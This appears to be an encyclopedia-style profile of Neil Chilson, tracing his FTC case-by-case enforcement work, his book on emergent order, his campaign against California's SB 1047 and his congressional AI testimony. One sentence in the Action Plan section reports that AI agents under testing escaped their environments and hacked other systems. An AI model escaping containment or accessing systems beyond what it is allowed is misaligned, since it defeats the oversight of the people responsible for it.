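# Neil Chilson: From FTC Chief Technologist to Head of AI Policy at the Abundance Institute

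## The Federal Trade Commission, the Koch network and the theory of emergent order, 2014 to 2023

Neil Chilson is an American lawyer and computer scientist who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation of new technology. Much of the dispute over AI regulation is about whether governments should write detailed duties for developers before anything goes wrong or apply general law to particular harms when they appear. Chilson has argued for the second approach for about a decade, first over privacy and cryptocurrency and later over AI. He developed these arguments at the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, years before ChatGPT was released.

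Chilson studied computer science at Harding University and the University of Illinois and law at George Washington University, then practised telecommunications law in Washington. In 2014 he became an adviser to Maureen Ohlhausen, a commissioner of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency and one of two agencies that enforce competition law. Ohlhausen was acting chairman by 2017, and Chilson became acting chief technologist in July of that year, according to his official FTC biography, *Neil Chilson*. He left in 2018 for the Charles Koch Institute and Stand Together, parts of the policy and philanthropic network that the industrialist Charles Koch funds. He then moved to the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University, a free-market research centre, and later to the Abundance Institute.

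### Enforcement by cases

The chief technologist's job is smaller than the title suggests. Chilson told the journalist Molly Wood that the post dates from 2010 and that most of its holders had been academics who stayed about a year and pushed one issue up the agenda. When the agency needs an expert for a lawsuit, its staff hire one. Wood (2019), in *The FTC has no chief technologist as it weighs big tech investigations*, pressed him on whether the post, by then empty for about a year, should be filled. Chilson answered that the agency needs technical people throughout its bureaus, not necessarily in the chairman's office.

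Most FTC privacy cases rest on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids deceptive and unfair practices. Deception means a misleading claim that matters to a consumer's choice. To prove unfairness, whether the product is a webcam or a used car, the agency must show three things: the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

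The FTC's case against Aaron's, a national rent-to-own company, shows how this works. Aaron's settled charges that it had knowingly played a direct part in its franchisees' use of secret monitoring software on rental computers. The software let employees take pictures of customers in their homes, often in private situations. Under the unfairness test, secret photographs of people at home are a serious injury, customers who do not know about the software cannot avoid it, and it is hard to think of a benefit that would outweigh the harm. The agency did not need a rule about webcams to bring the case. Writing one in advance would have required foreseeing that a rental shop might do this, and defining the forbidden software without also banning tools that only locate stolen laptops. However, the employees had already taken the pictures by the time Aaron's settled.

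Ohlhausen defended case-by-case enforcement on the ground that policymakers are bad at predicting the future. In *Painting the Privacy Landscape* (2017), she argued that each case takes in feedback on earlier ones from advocates, the market and the courts, so that principles build up gradually. Chilson made the same argument in *How to Govern Internet Platforms* (2021), a podcast with Trevor Burrus and Aaron Ross Powell, by comparing the FTC with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which he had dealt with as a telecommunications lawyer at a private firm. He argued that the FCC has to know a great deal about an industry's future because it writes rules for the whole industry, while the FTC has to know only the facts of one dispute. Chilson granted that written rules give businesses some certainty, at least for a while, and that case-by-case enforcement has to wait for something bad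 to happen. But he thought critics overstate this problem, because once a court has condemned a practice, other companies know the risk of continuing it.

This last reply needs courts to do the condemning, and most FTC privacy cases end in settlements that no judge has tested.

Chilson returned to the problem in a 2024 essay, *The Post-Chevron Case for More Case-by-Case*. That year the Supreme Court, in *Loper Bright*, had ended the Chevron doctrine, under which judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The essay proposes that Congress respond by having agencies decide more questions through individual cases, with the FTC's consumer protection work as the model. It recommends structural safeguards, closer congressional oversight and robust judicial review to address objections about legal uncertainty and arbitrary enforcement. These measures seem a reasonable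 answer to both objections, although they would place an agency under somewhat tighter supervision than the FTC was in 2017.

### Informational injury

If enforcement waits for injury, a lot depends on what counts as one. "Informational injury" was Ohlhausen's name for harm to a person from the misuse or exposure of information about them, including harm that is not financial. The FTC announcement of Chilson's appointment put the agency's work on the subject in his portfolio, and he later described it to Wood as his big focus. Ohlhausen's 2017 speech, which thanks Chilson for "important contributions", did not try to derive a definition from first principles. It looked back over the agency's privacy and data security cases, more than 500 of them, and sorted the harms into five kinds:

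- Deception that subverts a consumer's choice. The FTC alleged in 2011 that Google had told new Gmail users it would use their sign-up information only for email, then used it to populate a social network.
- Financial injury, such as the fraudulent charges that allegedly followed data breaches at the Wyndham hotel chain. Ohlhausen also counted the hours that victims spend on repairing the damage.
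- Injury to health or safety. A company called Accusearch sold illegally obtained telephone records, and stalkers and abusive former spouses used them to find and harass people.
- Unwarranted intrusion, as in the Aaron's case.
- Injury to reputation. The drug company Eli Lilly disclosed the email addresses of more than six hundred people who used Prozac.

Ohlhausen added that some of the injuries on the list would not create liability on their own, and that the FTC had never brought an unfairness case over harm to reputation alone.

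Chilson then helped organize a workshop of lawyers, economists and technologists on 12 December 2017. Ohlhausen (2018) reported in *PrivacyCon 2018 Opening Remarks* that the participants agreed fairly easily that privacy and security failures cause injuries other than lost money. These include medical identity theft, which can corrupt a patient's records, and doxing, the deliberate release of private facts about someone. The participants disagreed about what else to count as an injury. Some wanted to include any breach of the boundary between one person and another, or any use of data that goes against a person's expectations without benefiting them. Ohlhausen worried that some of these definitions would cover nearly all collection of information.

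The hardest disagreement was over how to treat risk when, for example, thieves have copied a database but nobody has yet misused it. One participant argued that the increased danger should count as well as the eventual harm. Another replied that on this view "literally everything, literally the existence of these businesses" would be actionable, according to Hogan Lovells' *FTC Release Staff Recap of Informational Injury Workshop*. Both positions seem to me too strong as readings of existing law, since the unfairness test already covers likely injury as well as actual injury but doesn't specify how likely the injury must be.

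Chilson had left by the time the staff report came out on 19 October 2018, the date given in a summary by the law firm Hunton. According to the FTC release, participants did not agree on when governments should intervene, but agreed that the first things to consider were how sensitive the information is, how a company will use it, and whether it identifies anyone. They also wanted more research. The project produced a vocabulary and some sensible questions, but not the measure Chilson had wanted. He told Wood that without one it is hard to know whether a remedy has reduced a problem.

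In February 2026 the FTC returned to the subject with a workshop on measuring injuries and benefits from consumer data, which it presented as a successor to the one in 2017. The tone would have suited Chilson. VanDruff and Cahill (2026), in *FTC's “Measuring Consumer Injuries and Benefits” Workshop*, quote the head of the consumer protection bureau, Chris Mufarrige, who criticised earlier commissions for trying to remake markets "in a central planner's vision". They also report the economist Alessandro Acquisti's point that privacy harms are largely intangible while the benefits of technology are easy to measure. This is a problem for the whole project, because a regulator who insists on numbers may end up counting mostly the benefits. VanDruff and Cahill add that the FTC still brings unfairness cases over data security even when it cannot quantify the injury precisely. The law firm Wiley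 notes in *FTC Examines Consumer Injuries and Benefits in the Data-Driven Economy* that the experts were still asking for better data eight years after the first workshop.

### The Blockchain Working Group

Chilson's other, smaller project at the agency was an internal Blockchain Working Group, which he announced in a post for the FTC in March 2018. (A blockchain is the shared ledger on which a cryptocurrency records its transactions.) On the same day, the FTC sued four people over alleged chain referral schemes, an old kind of fraud, that used bitcoin. CoinDesk's *US Trade Regulator Launches Blockchain Working Group* (2018) reported the announcement the following Monday. In the post, Chilson expected fraudsters to repackage familiar schemes with new technology, demand payment in cryptocurrency and hide assets in it. He also expected benefits, such as tools that give people more control over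 their data, and warned that established firms might use regulation to hobble new competitors.

The group had three goals: to build staff expertise, to coordinate enforcement and to think through what the technology meant for the agency. It made no new rules. The law firm Venable (2018) still described it as an internal initiative that August, and no published report of its work has surfaced, which leaves only the post itself. The post treats a new technology mostly as a new setting for old offences, which is fairly typical of Chilson's approach.

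### "Getting Out of Control"

Chilson's book *Getting Out of Control: Emergent Leadership in a Complex World*, published in September 2021, sets out the theory behind this approach. Its central idea is emergent order, a pattern that arises from many parts following simple rules, with nobody designing or controlling the whole. In an interview with the Institute for Humane Studies, Chilson gave the example of the wave at a sports stadium. A few people start it, and everyone else follows roughly one rule, which is to stand up when their neighbours stand and then sit down again. The band of standing people travels around the arena with a speed and direction that no single spectator has, and the people who started it cannot steer it.

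The idea has two sources, and Chilson names both. One is biology, where evolution produces intricate creatures without a designer and an ant colony does things that no ant could plan. The other is the economist Friedrich Hayek, whose term was "spontaneous order". Hayek's main case was the price system, and Chilson illustrated it with a pencil in the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *More Than the Sum of the Parts*, a podcast with the broadband advocate Christopher Mitchell. Aluminium goes into the little band that holds the eraser, and it also goes into cars. If it becomes scarce its price rises, and pencil makers and car makers each adjust without needing to know why. No office could collect everything that goes into those adjustments, partly because people cannot put much of what they know into words. (Try explaining how to ride a bicycle.)

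The dates suggest that Koch money gave Chilson's theory of emergent order a platform but was not its source. Ohlhausen's speech of September 2017 already praised the "emergent, adaptive nature" of case-by-case enforcement. In *Neil Chilson Helps Turn Knowledge Into Benefits for Humanity*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Chilson traces his interest in complex systems to James Gleick's *Chaos*, which he read as a child.

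The book turns the theory into six principles, which Chilson summarised for the institute:

1. Expect complicated results, even from simple actions.
2. Do not try to control what you cannot.
3. Be humble.
4. Push decisions down, close to the important information.
5. Improve the world by first improving yourself.
6. Learn from constraints, and choose them well.

Chilson includes self-improvement and constraints to correct the rest. He had noticed that firm believers in emergent order can slide into a kind of nihilism, in which everything will sort itself out and nobody needs to bother. He also says the book is a corrective to people's taste for grand design, and that neither design nor emergence is always better. This is a more modest claim than some of Hayek's followers make, and it means the theory cannot by itself rule out any particular law, but can only give reason to be suspicious of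 laws that need a lot of foresight.

The book's two policy case studies cover privacy and content moderation. Chilson wrote in a newsletter, *'Getting Out of Control' available September 23*, that several of the book's policy ideas came from an article he had just published.

### Legibility

That article, *Seeing (Platforms) Like a State* (2021), borrows from the political scientist James C. Scott. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), Scott studied grand government schemes that went wrong. One of his main terms is legibility, meaning how easily an outsider can read and record what people are doing. Villagers may manage well without surnames, but a census taker needs them, so the state makes everyone choose one. Likewise, people in two towns may each call the road between them by the other town's name, which is useful locally but not much use on a map. The mapmaker has to simplify, and the simplification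 serves the mapmaker's purpose at the expense of other people's.

Chilson adds a distinction between discovered legibility, as when a microscope reveals what was already there, and imposed legibility, as when a compulsory surname puts people into a category. The internet increases both. Computers have to read the traffic between them, so online activity is legible from the start, and platforms then sort and label it to choose which posts to show and to sell advertisements. He sees the backlash against large technology companies as a symptom of this change.

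Chilson draws his lessons by reversing the conditions under which, in Scott's account, such schemes turn disastrous. He advises against oversimplifying and favours small changes over sweeping ones. He also recommends limiting the central authority's power to impose its categories and giving the people inside the system ways to push back. He means this advice for companies as much as for governments. In the podcast with Burrus and Powell, he compared Reddit, where each community sets its own rules and members of a knitting forum can limit posts to knitting, with the general feeds of Facebook and Twitter, which apply one set of rules to everybody. Powell objected that deciding moderation questions case by case could never keep up with a billion users. Facebook's Oversight Board had taken months to reach one decision about Donald Trump. Chilson agreed that the centre cannot keep up, and said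 this is why decisions have to move outward, as far as the individual user who blocks someone.

Facebook's failure in Myanmar is a hard test for this view. Users there spread incitement during a genocide, and the company's software could not parse the text encoding they wrote in, as Paul Gowder recounts in *The Problem of Platform Knowledge*. Civil society organisations had to send an English speaker to raise the alarm. Chilson would predict part of this, since a distant company lacked local knowledge. But the incitement also came from the bottom up, and giving the users who spread it more power over moderation would hardly have stopped it, so someone had to bring the local knowledge to a centre that could act on it.

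Uitermark and Törnberg make a more general criticism in *Seeing Like a Platform* (2025). They argue that ideas from complexity science promise a society free of overbearing hierarchies but also enable new forms of domination and control. This could apply to Reddit, where communities write their own rules within software that the company writes.

### Harmful orders

*Getting Out of Control* seems to have had no substantial independent review. Most of the coverage has been friendly interviews, such as TechFreedom's *Complexity Theory in One Lesson* (2021) and Techdirt's *Getting Out Of Control*. The Institute for Humane Studies, which interviewed Chilson at length, had also hosted a workshop on the manuscript. The best criticism therefore comes from older writing on the same subject and from Mitchell, who liked the book but often opposes Chilson on policy.

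The main objection is that a pattern nobody designed may cause harm that nobody corrects. Storr and Martin (2008), in *On Perverse Emergent Orders*, argued from within Hayek's own tradition that mobs and destructive belief systems also arise spontaneously, so a spontaneous order is not necessarily beneficial. The economist Paul Krugman had accused popular writers on complexity of assuming that it is. In a passage that Bactra Review's *The Self-Organizing Economy* quotes, he denies that self-organisation is "necessarily, or even presumptively, a good thing". The stadium wave shows that order is possible without control, which nobody disputed, but it does not answer the objection because nothing is at stake in it.

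Chilson acknowledges the problem. The book gives widespread racism as an example of a terrible emergent order, a line Mitchell read back to him. In his interviews, Chilson answers that people do well as members of institutions that constrain them, such as families, schools, churches and governments, and he rejects the idea that libertarians should see such constraints only as limits on freedom. He argues that a bad order changes when individuals act and when they improve the "habits" of their institutions, meaning structures and feedback.

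This is sound enough as a guide to conduct, but as a guide to policy it omits the most important step, how to tell when a constraint should be a law. The book's use of Rosa Parks shows the gap. Mitchell objected that Parks was a trained activist who acted as part of a strategy, and Chilson conceded that the book oversimplifies the story and perhaps draws the wrong lesson from it. He still maintained that things would have gone differently without her individual action. That is true, but the Montgomery bus boycott ended after the Supreme Court had struck down segregation on the city's buses. A defender of Chilson could fairly reply that the segregation was itself imposed from above by law, though it still did not end on its own.

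Elsewhere, Chilson gives a conventional test for when the state should step in. He told *Issues in Science and Technology* that a factory that pollutes a river imposes costs on other people, and that policy may have to put those costs on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. His theory therefore allows for some regulation, but regulators should first identify an injury, as the FTC's unfairness test requires.

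Mitchell applied this to the large advertising companies. He argued that removing barriers to competition would never be enough, and that government must also act against private centralisation. Chilson replied that online tracking has created a great deal of value, that the test in US antitrust law is how conduct affects consumers, and that one should identify the harm to be prevented before choosing a remedy. He was most worried that the government can buy data it would otherwise need a warrant to collect. Mitchell responded by citing the files of the Stasi, the East German secret police. He argued that no company or agency should hold a database that detailed about people, regardless of how it uses the data.

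## California's SB 1047 and the campaign against it, 2024

By 2024 Chilson had moved into AI policy at the Abundance Institute. Chris Koopman founded the institute in Utah that year, after running the Center for Growth and Opportunity, where Chilson was a fellow. Koopman had earlier directed technology policy at the Mercatus Center, another free-market research centre, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Christopher Koopman*.

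The institute's stated mission is to create an environment in which new technologies can "grow, develop, and thrive". Koopman's model is the World Wide Web of the early 1990s, which grew quickly under few rules. The University of Utah's *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership* describes a team of 12 and a joint programme that starts with AI and energy. One aim listed on the institute's website is to "Shape public policies before emerging technologies go mainstream". For Chilson in 2024, that meant opposing an early rule, consistent with his advice that regulators should wait for an injury.

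Siviq's *Civic Intelligence*, a directory of non-profit filings, lists revenue of $7,096,663 and assets of $1,532,853 from the institute's 2024 filing. American charities do not have to name their donors publicly, and no list of the institute's donors is known to be public. It is therefore not publicly known how much of the money came from technology companies or from the Koch network, which had employed Chilson.

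### How the bill worked

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to prevent what the bill called critical harms. These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model that committed serious crimes on its own.

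LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists amended versions of SB 1047 dated 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August 2024. The coalition letter that Chilson signed uses the terminology of the 5 June text, so part of the letter was out of date by the end of June.

The June version of the bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication) at a cost of more than $100 million, as well as some heavily modified versions of those models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) estimated that the threshold was roughly ten times the computation used to train any model that existed then, so the bill would not have applied to any of them.

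Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol that specified the safety tests and the conditions for a shutdown. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, and had to add safeguards. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The 5 June text also included a "limited duty exemption" for a developer who could give reasonable assurance before training that the model would not come close to having a hazardous capability.

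A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would oversee the system, and the attorney general would enforce it in court. The June text set penalties of up to 10 per cent of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for later ones. For a model with $110 million in such costs, the maximums would be $11 million and $33 million.

Wiener softened the bill in August, partly at the request of the AI company Anthropic. The main changes were these:

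- Developers had to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law, where the June text had asked for "reasonable assurance".
- The attorney general could sue only when a critical harm had happened or was imminent.
- A Board of Frontier Models replaced the Frontier Model Division.
- Civil penalties for false statements replaced the criminal penalty for perjury.
- Anyone who spent less than $10 million on modifying a covered model did not become its developer.
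- The shutdown duty covered only models that the developer still controlled.

The Assembly passed this version by 49 votes to 15, and the Senate by 29 to 9.

### The coalition letter

The International Center for Law & Economics published the letter, which was sent to Wiener and the legislature. Chilson's signature was the first of ten, and most of the other signers came from free-market groups such as the Competitive Enterprise Institute.

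It opened with the precautionary principle, the rule that governments should restrict a new technology until its developers show that it is safe. The signers argued that the limited duty exemption would write this rule into law, because developers would have to guarantee before training began that nobody could misuse their models.

The bill required less than that. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) points out that the bill defined "reasonable assurance" as short of full or practical certainty. The exemption was also optional, so a developer who could not give the assurance could still train the model under the bill's other duties. But the timing was a defect. The California Chamber of Commerce observed that a developer has to train a model to test it, and so could hardly vouch for it beforehand. The Assembly committee also found this confusing and removed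 the exemption in June. That made the bill stricter in one respect, since every covered model now had to go through the whole process.

"Precautionary" fairly describes some of what remained. Nobody needed a licence to train a model, but from 2028 the committee's text would have required a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before release, which comes close to a permit. The version that passed relied on annual audits of the safety protocol.

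Defenders thought precaution was justified here. The committee quoted the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, which argued that AI advances faster than legislatures act, so rules made only after concrete harm occurs will almost certainly come too late. The policy writer Dean Ball disagreed in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, arguing that policy should respond to known facts and that forecasts by eminent scientists are weak evidence. But he also wrote that if models did become that dangerous, something like the amended bill would be among the lightest ways to deal with them. Much of the dispute was over how much evidence of danger a legislature should have before it acts.

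The complaint about compliance costs is weaker. The letter warned that following safety guidance from several sources and paying fees to the Frontier Model Division would burden "many AI companies" and push start-ups out of California, at a time when the state was running a deficit and relied on capital gains tax. It did not estimate the cost. Start-ups below the threshold had no such duties, and a company that spends $100 million on one training run can presumably afford some compliance staff. The committee also noted that leading developers already claimed to do similar risk assessments.

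Fear of the bill may itself have done some harm. Jeffrey Quesnelle, founder of the AI company Nous Research, wrote in September that the company had begun moving its corporate offices out of the state in response. The August amendments removed the Division, but Ball complained that the new Board kept most of the Division's important functions and that the Board's guidelines would probably become rules.

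#### The threshold in numbers

The letter also objected that the definition of a covered model would treat identical models differently. Suppose cloud computing costs 55 cents per 10^18 operations, and a firm trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations for $110 million. The bill would cover that model because it exceeds both thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million. If the price fell to 45 cents some months later, a rival could do the same computation for $90 million and have none of the duties.

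More generally, if an operation costs p dollars, the law applies only when the number of operations exceeds both 10^26 and 10^8/p. Once the price drops below a dollar per 10^18 operations, the cost test sets the threshold, which rises as the price falls further. At 45 cents, a developer can use about 2.2 × 10^26 operations without being subject to the law.

The letter called this "nonsensical", and the cost test is hard to defend as a way of finding dangerous models, because cheaper chips do not make a model safer. But the bill originally used computation alone, and according to Brookings the cost test was added later to keep smaller companies outside the law as computing became cheaper. Dropping the test would have fixed the inconsistency by regulating the rival too, which the signers presumably did not want. The committee treated the same gap as a safety concern, and noted that the legislature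 might have to revise the $100 million figure if cheaper models proved dangerous.

Other parts of this objection are weaker. The signers worried that the cost of a training run is hard to determine and that officials would search company accounts. The bill based that cost on average market prices for cloud computing, as the developer reasonably assessed them, so a firm's actual spending mattered little, though which operations belonged to one run could still be disputed. The letter also predicted that a company above the threshold would face regulation "in perpetuity". But the duties applied to particular models, and annual certification was required only while a model remained in use or on offer.

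The August version kept both tests. It let the Board change the computation figure starting in 2027 but adjusted the $100 million figure only for inflation, as the National Law Review explains, so the inconsistency remained.

#### Open-source models

The objection that held up best concerned open-source AI models, which anyone may download and modify. The signers conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but they expected it to phase out open models near the frontier. Much of the public argument was about the shutdown duty, since a developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers, but the bill's August wording settled that point.

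Responsibility for other people's modifications was harder to settle. The committee cited OpenAI's report that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 extra training examples, or about 200,000 tokens (word fragments). It compared this with a leaked and possibly unreliable specification that put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as much. Under the committee's text, the original developer remained responsible for a modified model until someone else had used 3 × 10^25 operations to modify it, nearly a third of the computation that brought a model under the bill. The committee itself doubted that a developer could guarantee safety across such a range of modifications.

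Brookings acknowledged that the bill would make open release harder wherever a jury thought it careless to release a dangerous model without restrictions. It added that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. But it argued that existing negligence law might impose the same liability anyway. That is a decent answer to the charge that SB 1047 invented a new liability, but it also means that this part of the bill would have added little protection. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a similar point about the whole bill, writing in *In Support of SB 1047* that it "does remarkably little". Ball thought the liability rules would make open models at the future frontier "challenging, if not impossible", and he did not think the amendments had fixed them.

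#### Did the letter misrepresent the bill?

Two days before the veto, Brookings published an article arguing that opponents had repeatedly misdescribed the bill. It criticises researchers at Caltech, the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, among others. It does not mention the coalition letter, but some of its criticism also applies there. The letter's word "guarantee" overstates the bill's standard in the way Brookings describes. The letter also warned of criminal liability for developers over "actions beyond their control", but the criminal risk that Brookings examines came from perjury, which requires a deliberate lie, so a developer would not be guilty of it merely because a stranger misused its model.

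On other points, the letter was more careful than the campaign around it. It stated the threshold correctly and made no claim about a kill switch, although the phrase "many AI companies" suggests that the bill covered more companies than it did.

### The veto

In September Chilson signed an *Open Letter* asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. Chilson is listed 84th of 228 signatories, most of them engineers, founders and academics. Four colleagues from the Abundance Institute also signed. The letter is short and mostly about open-source development and investment. Chilson's added comment makes a better argument, aimed at the August text. Chilson argues that if companies have to guess what courts will regard as reasonable care, the safest course is to do what everyone else does. A developer who tries a new safety method risks a large liability if it fails, so developers keep to existing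 methods, creating what Chilson calls an "AI Safety monoculture".

The worry is plausible, but it is in tension with Chilson's earlier view that critics of case-by-case enforcement make too much of legal uncertainty. The August amendments had moved SB 1047 partway towards case-by-case enforcement by making the attorney general wait for actual or imminent harm before suing. Chilson could fairly reply that the bill still required protocols and audits in advance. But a veto would not remove the pressure to conform, because developers already owed reasonable care under negligence law, and American courts treat common practice as evidence of care, though not conclusive evidence. Relying on lawsuits to work out the rules is also hardest to defend for harms this large, because thousands of people might die before the first case.

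Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system.

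In his veto message, Newsom agreed with the coalition letter that size and cost are poor grounds for regulation and that the bill might hold back innovation, but the two documents otherwise differ. Newsom did not mention open-source models or compliance fees, and his worry about small models points towards wider regulation. The letter had warned that California would become an outlier, while Newsom thought a California-only approach might well be justified. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, which is close to the opposite of Chilson's general position. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Wiener complained that the message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

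There is no good evidence that Chilson or the institute changed the outcome. The veto message cites neither letter, and the bill had much larger opponents. Google, Meta and OpenAI were against it, as Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53, another Wiener bill. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI (the most advanced models).

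SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, and issue a report with each new model. Developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law sets no particular safety standard, and the maximum penalty is $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

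SB 53 also changed the threshold in a way that addresses the letter's arithmetic. It keeps the line at 10^26 operations but no longer considers what the training run cost, so both firms in the earlier example would have to publish at least a basic report, whether they had paid $110 million or $90 million. The fuller duties depend on whether a developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Two identical models can therefore still carry different obligations, but a fall in the price of computing no longer determines which obligations apply.

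Chilson seems not to have taken a public position on SB 53. The Reason Foundation, also libertarian, published *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, which approved of the law because it gives the state information about emerging risks and leaves developers room to experiment.

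## Testimony to Congress, state AI bills and federal preemption, 2023 to 2026

Chilson was already arguing against AI-specific rules in Congress before the fight over SB 1047 began. He testified to the Senate Rules Committee on AI and elections on 27 September 2023, while he was still at the Center for Growth and Opportunity. In March 2024 he criticised President Biden's executive order on AI before a House subcommittee, in a statement titled *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Chilson, 2024). By 2025 his main concern was the growing number of state AI bills, and he wanted Congress to override the restrictive ones.

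### Election advertising

The REAL Political Advertisements Act, a bill before the Senate in 2023, would have required a notice on political ads whose images or video were made wholly or partly with generative AI. Chilson (2023), in *Testimony Before the United States Senate Committee on Rules and Administration*, objected that nobody can separate AI from ordinary software. He described an imaginary ad manager, Sarah, who asks ChatGPT for slogans, accepts Microsoft Word's text predictions and puts the script through Google Translate. Her colleagues film with a camera that detects faces by algorithm, then use editing software to replace power lines with blue sky. He argued that if all of this counts as AI, nearly every ad would need the notice, making it useless to voters.

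The example is weaker than it seems. The notice applied to pictures and video, so Sarah's slogans and translations would not have triggered it. The missing power lines might have. That is a defect in the bill, but a better definition could fix it. Chilson cited Google's new rule for political advertisers, which exempted edits that did not affect an ad's claims.

He also argued that generative AI makes content cheaper to produce, but that the hard part of deceiving voters is often reaching them, and that people can send deceptive text messages without AI. He expected more political speech of every kind, with no change in the ratio of truth to lies. He pointed to laws that apply regardless of the technology, such as defamation law, as a way to deal with the lies. That fits his preference for case-by-case enforcement and has the same weakness, since a defamation suit is unlikely to finish before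 election day.

Many states legislated anyway, and by July 2026, 31 had laws on AI-generated political deepfakes, according to *Weekly Updates*, a newsletter from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation for clients. Federal courts had blocked the California and Hawaii laws over possible conflicts with the First Amendment, and those rulings lend some support to Chilson's warning about limits on political speech.

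### The Action Plan comment

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked the public for ideas for an AI Action Plan. Chilson replied in March with Josh Smith, who leads the Abundance Institute's energy work. Chilson and Smith (2025), in *Comment on Request for Information*, asked for "muscular executive action", much of it aimed at the states. Their main AI proposals were:

- An executive order declaring that the country should have one light-touch regime for AI, with guidance on when a state's AI rules would cost it federal money, including grants from the broadband programme BEAD.
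- Federal legislation to preempt restrictive state rules. It could limit developers' liability for what other people do with general-purpose models, exempt developers who follow a set of basic practices from other requirements, and create a "right to compute", under which government would need a compelling reason to restrict the lawful use of computers.
- Support from the attorney general for private lawsuits under the dormant commerce clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits state interference with interstate trade even where Congress has passed no law.
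- White House review of all proposed federal AI rules, weighing their benefits against their costs.
- A federal "sandbox", in which companies could test products under temporary relief from some regulations.
- The release of government text, images and audio for training AI.

The energy half of the comment called for connecting new power plants to the grid within a year, faster environmental reviews and looser radiation standards for nuclear plants.

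Chilson and Smith wanted to regulate how AI is used. In their view, models "pose no inherent consumer risks until applied to specific purposes", so liability should fall mainly on the deployer, the business that builds a model into a product. A hospital chooses to use a diagnostic tool and can test it on its own patients, while the developer of the underlying model may not know that the tool exists. This approach makes sense for most commercial harms but works less well when the problem starts with the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI have since disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters reported in December 2026. Those agents were still in testing, so a rule for deployers would not have applied to them.

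Some of the comment's ideas soon became policy. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the BEAD money. These measures closely resemble ideas in the comment, but other groups were also asking for preemption, and there is no public evidence that the comment was the source.

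### Is the AI market competitive?

Chilson testified twice in the first two days of April 2025. At the first hearing, which was mostly about energy, he praised Texas for adding 25 gigawatts of generating capacity from 2021 to 2023, "almost double what other U.S. grids added", according to the transcript, published as the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *America's AI Moonshot* (2025). The Action Plan comment lists 15 gigawatts for the second-highest grid, so Texas added about two-thirds more. Tyson Slocum of Public Citizen, a consumer group, warned the same subcommittee that a surge in electricity demand predicted in the early 2000s never came, and that overbuilding could leave taxpayers and electricity customers with the bill.

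The next day Chilson told a House Judiciary subcommittee that AI does not lack competition and that the main threat to it is overregulation. In *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, Chilson (2025) treats AI as an ecosystem of layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A change in one layer affects the others. For instance, a chip shortage gives model developers a reason to make their own chips. This view applies the theory of emergent order to antitrust, and it is a fair warning against studying each layer as a separate market.

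Chilson's best evidence of competition concerns models. Eleven developers had built models at the level of GPT-4 in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a surprisingly efficient one. In cloud computing, the leader's share had slipped from 33 to 30 per cent, but much of the gain went to Microsoft and Google, so the rivalry is mainly among three giants. He also cited $131.5 billion in venture capital and a chart with 2,011 company logos, but these measure growth more than competition, because a thousand new applications can all depend on the same few suppliers. In his own example, a smartphone app uses an OpenAI model, which runs on Microsoft's cloud, which runs on Nvidia's chips.

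By late 2026 the claim about models had held up well. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in October on the index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took it in November, with an OpenAI model second. The research group Epoch AI also estimated in September that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year.

Chilson's claim about chips looks weaker. He had said that AMD, Google, Amazon and Chinese companies were investing billions to erode Nvidia's lead. In November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua. A profit of 56 cents on every dollar of sales is hard to reconcile with "intense" competition in every layer. Such profits may still attract rivals in time, as Chilson would expect, but until then customers are paying a lot.

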